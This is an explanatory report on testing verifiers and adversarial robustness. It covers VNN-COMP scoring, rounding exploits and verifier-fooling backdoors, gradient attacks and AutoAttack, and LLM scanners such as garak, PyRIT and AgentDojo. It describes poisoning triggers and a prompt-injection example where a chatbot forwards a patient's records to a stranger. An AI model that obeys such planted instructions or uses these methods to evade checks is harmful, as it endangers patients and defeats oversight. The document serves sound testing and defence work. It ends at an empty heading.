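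In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published the results under two rules. One required the counterexample to work exactly on the organisers' machine, and the other allowed an error of 0.000001.

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
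| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

For every tool, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of wrong answers rose, so whether 433 answers counted as proofs or mistakes depended on a difference of one millionth.

### How the organisers now check a counterexample

Allowing a tolerance can make a true property appear false. In the small network from the hand proof, y never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the checker accepts inputs up to 0.000001 outside that range, the input (1.000001, 0) gives y = 2.000002 and appears to refute the property.

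For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the input to meet its conditions exactly. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and sorted the results as follows.

| Input conditions | Output conditions | Points | Can it overturn another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met exactly | Met exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Met exactly | Missed by at most 0.0001 | 10 | No |
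| Met exactly | Missed by more | −150 | No |
| Not met | Any | −150 | No |

The second row protects a tool that finds a real counterexample so close to the limit that rounding hides the violation. It also lets two contradictory answers both earn full points. Suppose the claim is that y always stays below 2.00005. A tool that submits the input (1, 0) as a counterexample gets 10 points, even though it gives y = 2, which is 0.00005 too low to violate the claim. A tool that correctly proves the claim also gets 10 points.

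Fixing the software makes the competition's verdicts repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they are correct, because the reference run is also a rounded calculation. It uses the processor in whichever type of machine the team chose, so borderline cases could still depend on the hardware. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. A hospital can take the simpler option of running the counterexample on the machine it will use.

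### Networks that exploit rounding

Rounding errors matter more because an attacker can search for the cases they affect. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took an ordinary trained network that a complete verifier had reported robust around certain images. They developed an efficient search for altered images that broke those guarantees when the network ran in rounded arithmetic. They also showed how to design a network that makes an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

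A dishonest supplier could use the second approach. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor that a leading complete verifier missed because of rounding. The paper proposes a simple defence of adding very small random changes to the weights to upset the delicate balance the backdoor needs. It also warns that other numerical attacks probably exist.

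*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the problem also affects verifiers that round their own limits correctly. It presents networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as numerical precision or the order of additions, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable.

Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model the rounding in both the network and its own calculations, either accurately or conservatively. A conservative model can use a standard limit on the error in a sum of n products. In 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order of the additions, the error is at most about

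n × 0.00000006 × (the sum of the products' sizes, ignoring signs)

If a final layer adds 1,000 products whose sizes total 50, each score could be wrong by up to 0.003. If two scores are wrong in opposite directions, the gap between them could be off by up to 0.006, so a proved lead of 0.01 would still hold but a lead of 0.005 might not. The verifier also has to carry forward errors from earlier layers, which makes the error bound looser in a deep network.

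The same formula detects the trick with 16,777,216. The sizes of its three terms add up to about 33.6 million, so the possible error is about 6, while the correct answer is only 1. A verifier that included this limit would not certify the network. But the limit applies to one number format. If the hospital later switches the whole calculation to 16-bit numbers to save time, the possible error becomes about 8,000 times larger, and the old proof no longer covers the network the hospital runs.

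### Tests with known answers

Some benchmarks test verifiers on questions whose answers the designer already knows. SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, turns logic puzzles into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof that verification is hard. It has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, each using 2 to 100 true-or-false variables. The networks each have one hidden layer, with one neuron for every clause and two for every variable.

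One output checks the clauses and the other rejects any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. Two neurons per variable are enough for this second task, because

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between. A verifier that reports a proof for a solvable puzzle must contain a mistake, whether or not any other tool finds the solution.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and the University of Kent's new tool, Bright, answered all 100 questions correctly. CORA proved all 50 true properties and found 49 of the 50 solutions, but answered the remaining question incorrectly. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, which could be invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. A search would submit an invalid counterexample if it stopped at 0.999 instead of 1.

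These networks are tiny and use only basic operations, so a perfect score doesn't rule out bugs in the code for convolutional networks or transformers. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test a wider range. It contains 26 networks, including vision transformers, with 206 planted counterexamples. Like the canaries in a privacy audit, these are known only to the tester.

A planted counterexample has to satisfy two conflicting requirements. The network must get it wrong, but an ordinary attack must not find it, because many verifiers run an attack first and would never reach the code that writes proofs. Zhou and colleagues proceed in four steps:

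1. Pick a random change to an input, within the perturbation radius, and a random wrong label for the result.
2. Train the network to give that wrong label by only a small margin. A larger margin makes the counterexample easier to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to resist attacks on every input. Each round reuses the attacks from several recent rounds, because training against only the newest one tends to undo earlier progress.
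4. Run a stronger attack and discard any planted counterexample that it finds, along with any that the network ended up classifying correctly.

Half of the benchmark's original examples have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't pass by answering "false" every time. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The competition uses a smaller version of the benchmark, with two networks and 60 questions. Five tools, including α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, each proved 14 properties, the most of any tool. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck found 39 and gave no wrong answers, while NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight wrong answers. SuperSimple, which searches with one standard attack, found no counterexamples, so they were successfully hidden from that attack. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, and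 knowing its design may have helped their tool.

A verifier can also pass this test by running out of time. CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples but reported no false proofs. This result is consistent with a sound tool, but an unsound tool could produce it too if it timed out before reaching the bug.

ACT also has a check that works even when a property is true. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares every value with the limits that the verifier calculated. In the small network, the input (1, 1) gives z1 = 2. If the verifier had calculated that z1 is at most 1.5, this sample would reveal the bug, even if the final answer were right. Samples can miss errors that appear only at unusual inputs, so passing this check doesn't prove that the verifier is correct.

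### Proofs that another program can check

A more reliable approach is to make the verifier write down its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. For linear conditions, the written proof can be a short list of multipliers. Take the impossible case from the account of β-CROWN, where z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and z3 = x1 − 0.5, and the case requires z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 and z3 ≥ 0. The multipliers 1, 1 and −2 prove that no input fits:

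z1 + z2 − 2z3 = 2x1 − 2x1 + 1 = 1

The three conditions require the left side to be at most 0, but it always equals 1. The checker needs only multiplication and addition, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers.

A complete proof is a tree of cases with a list like this at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, for example that a split on z1 includes both z1 ≤ 0 and z1 ≥ 0, and then checks each list. It can do this in exact fractions, so the verifier's rounding errors usually don't invalidate the proof. If the verifier had written −1.9 instead of −2, the sum would be 0.1x1 + 0.95. Since x1 is at least −1, the sum would still be at least 0.85, which preserves the contradiction.

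Marabou was the first well-known neural network verifier to produce proofs of this kind. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where it produced proofs in almost all cases and added little to the running time. The method relies on the simplex algorithm and piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, so it doesn't directly cover the exponentials in a transformer.

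Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and could contain bugs. Researchers later wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that this checker accepts only valid proofs. NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking proofs. But each of these systems was developed for a particular verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that Marabou's proofs can't be used to test most other tools, which is one reason they built a benchmark instead.

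Proof size is another obstacle. In the β-CROWN tests described earlier, the verifier still examined about 208,000 cases per question with the better splitting rule. If each case needed 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes, the proof would be about 1.7 gigabytes. Developers can shorten proofs by merging cases or storing fewer numbers, but some properties may have no short proof.

SAT solvers, which are programs that solve pure logic puzzles, have already adopted checkable proofs. For years, the main track of their annual competition has required solvers to support any claim that a puzzle has no solution with a proof that a separate program can check. Researchers have accepted even enormous proofs, including a 200-terabyte one from 2016 about colouring whole numbers. Logic is an easier setting than neural network verification because each proof step is a short list of true-or-false conditions,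 with no rounding. SAT solvers also share a proof format, so one checker can serve many of them.

VNN-COMP has no such requirement, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a long-term goal. Bound propagation tools may be closer to meeting it than they appear, because the slopes and multipliers that β-CROWN calculates could serve as the written proof. A checker could use them to repeat the final calculation carefully without repeating the search. Until tools save these values, the best substitute is to run two verifiers that share as little code as possible. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN would be a poor pair because both use auto_LiRPA, and a bug there could affect both.

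A checked proof in exact arithmetic doesn't cover rounding errors on the hospital's machine, so the hospital needs a proved lead larger than any change those errors could cause.

### Proving the wrong thing

A proof can be correct and checked but still irrelevant, because a checker cannot determine whether the proved property is the one the buyer meant to ask about. The benchmarks contain several examples of specifications that don't match the real requirement.

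One benchmark tests whether a network can keep a small drone stable. The α,β-CROWN and vibecheck tools settled all 80 questions and proved 68 properties. To make verification possible, the benchmark's designers replaced the equations for the drone's motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone still has to show that a real drone behaves closely enough like it.

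Another benchmark tests whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a camera moves when a robot rolls across a room.

A benchmark for object detection counts a property as true if at least one box in the network's output still identifies the right object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties. A network could satisfy this rule while reporting cars that aren't there, which would be dangerous if a self-driving car braked for them.

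Simple mistakes can be worse than deliberate simplifications. Suppose an engineer types a lower limit of 0.6 and an upper limit of 0.5 for one pixel. No image meets both limits, so no counterexample exists and the verifier correctly proves any property the engineer asks about. If the engineer forgets that the file describes the forbidden output and writes the desired one instead, the verifier may prove that the network never produces the desired output.

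A hospital can catch many of these mistakes before it relies on a proof. It can use the verifier to find any image that meets the input conditions, with no condition on the output, and have a radiologist look at it. It can also run the same specification on a network it knows is bad. If the verifier proves the property for a network that labels every X-ray "no pneumonia", the specification is wrong.

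## How do adversarial robustness libraries test a classifier?

Verifiers run out of time on many networks, so most developers instead run attacks from a robustness library and report the network's robust accuracy.

### Why small changes add up

A CIFAR-10 classifier receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". An attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, a change most people would barely notice.

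To raise the total, the attacker adds 8/255 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Each change moves the total by only 0.0003, but they all push in the same direction:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The classifier now labels a dog image that originally scored −0.9 as a cat. If the attacker had picked the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would have moved by only about 0.02. A network can therefore classify grainy images accurately and still fail under attack.

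A ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs until one of its neurons switches on or off, so the same arithmetic works for small changes to the input, even though deep networks aren't linear.

### Following the gradient

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, changes every pixel once:

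new x = x + r × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

If three pixels have values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90 and gradients of 0.4, −0.02 and 1.1, an attack with a radius of 0.03 changes the values to 0.53, 0.17 and 0.93. The second pixel moves as far as the others despite its small gradient. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving one pixel less would not let the attacker move another further.

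One step is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, but it can overshoot on a network. Suppose the correct label's lead over its rival depends on one input:

lead = 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) + 2 × ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.3

The original input is x = 0, where the lead is 0.7, and the attacker may move x by up to 1. The lead's gradient at x = 0 is negative, so the fast method jumps to x = 1. The lead there is also 0.7, so the attack fails, even though the classifier mislabels x = 0.5, where the lead is −0.3.

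Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

next x = clip(x + a × sign(gradient of the loss at x))

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the radius.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel by a small step, a.
3. Clip the result, which means returning any pixel that is now more than r from its original value to the limit, and keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
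4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then try again from other random starting points.

With a = 0.25, PGD moves from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5 and finds the wrong label in two steps.

### Attacks that see only the outputs

Both methods need the network's parameters to calculate the gradient. An attacker who can only send images and read the scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the score changes. For a 64-by-64 X-ray, that takes 4,097 runs of the network per step, or about 82,000 for a 20-step attack. Random search usually needs far fewer. It changes a patch of the image, keeps the change if the correct label's lead falls, and tries another patch.

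When a service returns only a label, an attacker can start from a different image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original, staying just inside the wrong label's region. Attackers can also train their own network on similar data, attack it, and send the altered images to the real target. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

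A hospital that limits queries can slow down the first three methods, but the fourth may need only a single query.

### Training on attacked images

The main defence is adversarial training, which attacks every batch during training and teaches the network the right labels for the altered images. It looks for parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: the sum over training images of [the largest loss at x + δ, for any change δ within r]

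PGD approximates the inner part by searching for the worst δ, and ordinary training handles the outer part.

The inner search slows training because, with three PGD steps, the program calculates three gradients for the pixels before it calculates one for the parameters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by training mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In their tests, using more than one step in the first stage added almost no robustness. The reduced computation let them train a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images, when the largest earlier networks had about 200 million parameters.

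More training data greatly improves both robustness and ordinary accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with different mixtures of real and computer-generated images. With real images alone, it resisted a 40-step PGD attack on 57% of test images and classified 77% of unaltered ones correctly. When nine-tenths of the training images were generated, these figures rose to 74% and 94%.

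Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design. On average, the robust ones were less accurate by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100. These averages include many older networks, and recent ones tend to lose less accuracy. A hospital should ask how accurate the same design is without the defence, a figure that papers on robustness rarely include.

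### CleverHans, Foolbox and ART

CleverHans, released in 2016, was one of the earliest libraries of attacks. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. In *cleverhans (v1.0.0)*, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues use the story as a metaphor for systems that score well on a test without understanding the task. Researchers at OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University first maintained the library, and a University of Toronto laboratory later took over. It works with PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2, and its tutorials cover the two gradient attacks described above. According to SourcePulse's *cleverhans by cleverhans-lab*, its developers tested it on Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, both years out of date. The library is now more useful for learning how attacks work than for testing a current network.

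Foolbox came from a laboratory at the University of Tübingen. Many attacks test whether a change within a radius r can fool the network, but *Foolbox* (2017) describes attacks that look for the smallest change that fools it. One run then gives the robust accuracy at every radius. If the smallest changes found for five images are 1, 3, 5, 9 and 12 shades, robust accuracy is 60% at a radius of 4 shades and 40% at 8. The developers rewrote the library in 2020 for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, which made it much faster. The PyPI page for version 3.3.4 lists tests with PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021. By May 2026, the Foolbox code had not changed for more than a year.

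The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers much more. IBM developed it and moved it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, where the foundation's AI and data group now hosts it. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains that version 1.0 added support for tables of data and for models other than neural networks, because companies often keep their data in tables. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.3.0*, a set of release notes from the project, describes how that version extended the library to four kinds of threat:

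- Evasion means altering an input to a finished model. For example, a patient might alter an X-ray to support an insurance claim.
- Poisoning means altering the training data. Someone could add a small mark to X-rays labelled "no pneumonia", so that the network learns to clear any image with the mark.
- Extraction means copying a model through its answers. A competitor could send the network thousands of X-rays and train its own network on the results.
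- Inference means learning about the training data, for example through a membership inference attack.

ART also provides defences. IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety* lists cleaning up inputs before classification, adding attacked examples to the training data, and detecting altered inputs while the model is in use. A defence in the library may not work. ART includes thermometer encoding, for instance, which researchers broke in 2018.

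ART is the best maintained of the three. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.20.0* adds support for recent versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, and drops two outdated frameworks. In June 2026, Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed version 1.20.1 as the newest of 67 releases. That version has a security flaw that Release Alert lists with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. A component for the Kubeflow workflow system loads model files in a way that can run code hidden inside them, so an auditor who used it to test a stranger's model could give an attacker control of the computer.

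| | CleverHans | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Evasion | Evasion | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference |
| Works with | PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow 2 | PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others |
| Best use in 2026 | Learning | Finding the smallest harmful change | Testing several threats with one tool |

### Defences that only hid the gradient

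For years, researchers often took failed attacks as evidence of robustness when the defence had only hidden the gradient that the attacks needed.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. Pixels of 130 and 131 both become 128, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Both gradient attacks then leave the image unchanged, and robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. But the network is no safer, because an attacker can still raise the pixel from 130 to 138, which rounds to 144. This 8-shade change to the image changes the network's input by 16 shades.

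An attacker can get around this defence by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, then applying the resulting changes to the real system. Defences can also hide the gradient with randomness, so each calculation gives a different direction. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random runs.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and attacks adapted to them broke six completely and one partly. Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but many of those tests were too weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke all 13 published defences they examined, most of which had come with such tests.

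Simple checks would have exposed many of these failures. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, since it can replace the image with another. An attack that uses the gradient should do better than one that sees only the outputs, and extra steps shouldn't make an attack weaker. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an automatic check that detected 11 of 12 known cases of hidden gradients. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

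### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, removes another source of error, the tester's choice of settings. It always runs the same four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four:

- Auto-PGD with the usual training loss. This version of PGD shortens its steps when it stops making progress.
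- Auto-PGD with a loss based on differences between scores, aimed at one wrong label after another.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches and uses no gradients.

The second attack is there because the usual loss can fail on a very confident network. If the correct label's score is 200 higher than any other, the wrong labels have probabilities of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit number can't be that small, so the computer stores zero and the gradient disappears. A developer could cause this without changing a single label, simply by multiplying every score by 100. The other loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference by another. In its simplest form, it uses

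(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Scores of 12, 9 and 6 give 3/6, or 0.5, and scores of 1,200, 900 and 600 give the same result.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example of what the extra attacks add. A robust network classified 46 of 50 images correctly. Foolbox's basic PGD attack left 29 correct, or 58%. The first Auto-PGD attack left 27, and the second brought the total down to 26, or 52%. Fifty images are far too few to measure the network's robustness precisely, but the comparison is fair because all the attacks used the same images.

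### What the leaderboard shows

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published defences and lets anyone download many of the networks. To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if it has generally nonzero gradients, uses no randomness, and doesn't run an optimisation loop for each prediction.

The table gives the top leaderboard entry for two datasets, together with a higher published result for each from outside the leaderboard.

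| Images and radius | Network | Year | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 2025 | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, first on the leaderboard | 2024 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, r = 8/255 | Ordinary network with no defence | | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, r = 4/255 | Billion-parameter transformer (Wang and colleagues) | 2024 | 71.0% |
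| ImageNet, r = 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse, first on the leaderboard | 2024 | 62.12% |

The leaderboard is no longer a complete guide to the best results. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that its newest entries dated from 2024. The leaderboard uses different perturbation radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the similar percentages don't mean that ImageNet is as easy as CIFAR-10.

Robust accuracy is an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because a better attack can only lower it, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the networks that Kaulen trained to be provably robust had certified accuracies of about 35%, less than half the leader's robust accuracy of 73.71%. Much of this difference comes from the networks rather than the tests. RobustBench includes one network with a proof, from 2020, which resists AutoAttack on 32.64% of images and is provably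 robust on 32.24%, a gap of about 40 of the 10,000 test images. But it classifies only 45% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94% for the leader. A buyer therefore has to choose between a much more accurate network that resists known attacks and a much less accurate one whose robustness is proved.

### When AutoAttack is too weak

Some defences change an already robust network after training. MeanSparse, for example, replaces values inside the network with their average when they are close to it. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also creates flat regions where the gradient is zero, much as rounding the pixels does. RobustBench records the results of stronger attacks on MeanSparse and on another addition, a layer that solves a differential equation.

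| Addition | Images | Robust accuracy before | After, under AutoAttack | After, under stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equation layer | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the whole gain disappeared each time. This casts doubt on the top ImageNet entry. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that its method raised that network's robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%, but both figures come from AutoAttack.

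For conventional networks, AutoAttack seems much more reliable. Of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, only five have a best-known robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below their AutoAttack result, and all five have unusual components. This supports Croce and colleagues' decision to restrict what they accept, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the other networks may never have been tested with a separate attack designed for them.

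The leaderboard's rules exclude randomised defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomised defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than any figure in the earlier table. Its test used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random runs. This average still has about 22% of the random error of a single run, which may be enough to make the attack change many pixels in the wrong direction. Repeating the test with the gradient averaged over several hundred runs would show whether the result holds up.

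### Changes outside the radius

AutoAttack's usual settings cover small changes to individual pixels, but images can change in many other ways. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified 22% to 39% correctly. Fog was an especially bad case for adversarial training, which they report helps on average across a standard set of corruptions.

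Robustness also depends on how a test measures the size of a change. *Auto-ART* tested ten networks from the leaderboard with several measures and found that the worst result averaged 23.5 percentage points lower. But some protection carries over between measures. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against changes limited at each pixel, and it also beat the previous records under two other measures, by about 13 and 14 points.

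A network can resist small changes to an image and still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks tested matched people's answers about half the time, whereas the majority answer of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

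The two networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person's answer and their average agreement with people had to be 50%. A better test used 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult, so the gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

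Physical attacks often make large changes to a small area. Someone could tape a piece of patterned metal to a patient's chest before an X-ray, turning some pixels from black to white, a change of 255 shades that is far beyond a radius of 8. The pattern also has to work at different angles and positions, so a realistic test has to vary both. ART can simulate this by optimising a patch over many rotations and sizes, but testers would still need to try the patch with real equipment.

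AutoAttack can't reveal most poisoning either, because it starts from a finished network and clean test images. If a network has learned to label an X-ray healthy whenever it contains a certain bright mark, its robust accuracy at 8 shades may still be high, since changes that small can't produce the mark. Finding such a backdoor usually requires access to the training data or a separate search for triggers.

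### Testing a defence on its own terms

RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. It publishes the best-known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack result and accepts new attacks from outside contributors. AutoAttack also gives a warning when a network's behaviour suggests the result may be too high.

To design an adaptive attack, a tester first works out which part of the defence would stop an ordinary attack. If that part is a rounding step, the tester replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If it is a detector that rejects suspicious images, the tester adds the detector's score to the loss, so that the attack searches for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. The tester then increases the number of steps and random starts until the classifier's accuracy under attack stops falling.

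This work takes time and skill, and two testers may get different results, so it can't easily produce a ranking. Croce and colleagues argue that a standard test is accurate enough for most networks that meet their rules. A hospital can reasonably run AutoAttack first, because a bad result shows with little effort that the network isn't robust. If the result is good and the network contains anything unusual, the hospital should pay someone who didn't build the defence to try to break it.

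## What tools test the robustness of language models?

AutoAttack and similar tools change an image's pixels slightly and check whether the classifier's label changes. Chatbots read text and reply with text instead of a label, so people who test language models have built separate tools.

Gradient attacks are harder to use on language models than on image models because text consists of discrete tokens. An attack can darken a pixel by one shade, but the smallest change it can make to text is a whole token. Researchers have adapted gradient attacks to choose replacement tokens, but the search is slow and often fails.

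Researchers also have no agreed measure of a small change to text. Deleting "no" from "no sign of pneumonia" reverses the meaning, whereas a complete rewrite can preserve it. The TextAttack library deals with this by swapping words for others with similar meanings, mainly to test text classifiers. But an attacker who wants harmful advice from a chatbot can type anything and has no reason to keep changes small.

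A chatbot's failures are harder to recognise than a classifier's wrong label, because a chatbot can give dangerous advice, reveal private data or obey someone other than its user in many different ways. Many chatbots also run on a company's own servers, so testers see only the model's replies. The company may replace the model without notice or suspend an account that sends harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated scoring, excluded commercial models for both reasons.

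Microsoft (2024) reports that Counterfit, its existing tool for attacking conventional models, did not meet its needs for generative AI.

### How a scanner works

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple structure that the newer tools share. A scanner has a source of test prompts, a connection to the model, a scorer that decides whether each attack worked, and a report. The report's main figure is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the scorer counts as successful.

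The prompts may come from a fixed list or from a second language model that adapts them to the tested model's replies. The simplest scorers look for set phrases, such as an apology that suggests the model refused. Others use a trained classifier or an LLM judge, which is a large language model with written instructions for assessing responses.

The main tools test for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse. Some also test for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads.

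| Tool | Maintainer | Risks covered | Usual scorer | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia, with outside contributors | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks, false information, harmful content | Mostly fixed rules, some models | Active, version 0.18.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft's AI Red Team | Whatever goal the tester sets, including jailbreaks and harmful content | Mostly LLM judges | Active, version 1.2.1 |
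| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | Harmful requests, including cybercrime, weapons, misinformation and copyright | A classifier trained for the benchmark | A 2024 benchmark still used in research |

garak works best as a broad first check. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts designed to expose a particular weakness. The tool collects five responses per prompt by default and checks them with detectors suited to that probe.

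A model can fail fewer tests because it is less capable. In an example from NVIDIA, ChatGPT failed more tests involving encoded text than an older GPT-3 model did. The older model probably couldn't decode most of the text, so it couldn't follow the instructions it contained.

garak also compares each result with those of a reference group of models. If the group passes a test 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a model that passes 70% of the time gets a score of −2. The group needs recent models to remain a useful standard, but garak's documentation warns that frequent updates make runs hard to compare.

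PyRIT gives testers more control. It has a command-line scanner, a browser interface for manual testing and a Python framework for building new attacks (Microsoft, *PyRIT*). It can hold long conversations with a model and test complete applications. Microsoft also runs PyRIT's attacks through a hosted service, and Microsoft (2025) announced major improvements to that service for testing models and agents.

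PyRIT's scorers began as simple text searches for words such as "Sorry". *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains why the PyRIT team moved to LLM judges and then collected several hundred human-labelled examples to test them. Scorer errors can affect the attack as well as the report. A multi-turn attack stops when a scorer marks its goal as reached, so a false positive can end the conversation before the model fails.

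HarmBench is a standard test for comparing attacks and defences. It has 400 text requests, and its main classifier checks whether a response is a clear example of the requested behaviour. For copyright requests, HarmBench checks whether the response reproduces the protected text. The fixed requests make results easier to compare, but they have been public since 2024, so developers can train their models to refuse them. The main classifier is also based on an older model, Llama 2, which was released in 2023.

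### Testing an agent that reads untrusted text

An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or online banking. Suppose the hospital's chatbot can also send messages. A letter it summarises might contain an instruction to forward a patient's records to a stranger, and the chatbot might follow it.

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs published in 2024, tests whether AI agents follow instructions that an attacker has placed in the material they read. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests in simulated settings, including an office, a bank and a travel service. After each test, ordinary code checks what the agent did, for example whether it sent money to the attacker's account.

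AgentDojo uses code to check the agent's actions, which is much easier than deciding whether a paragraph is harmful, so it avoids most of the uncertainty of an LLM judge. But the code detects only the outcomes its designers specified. The benchmark also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

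### How a 2% failure rate becomes 6.7%

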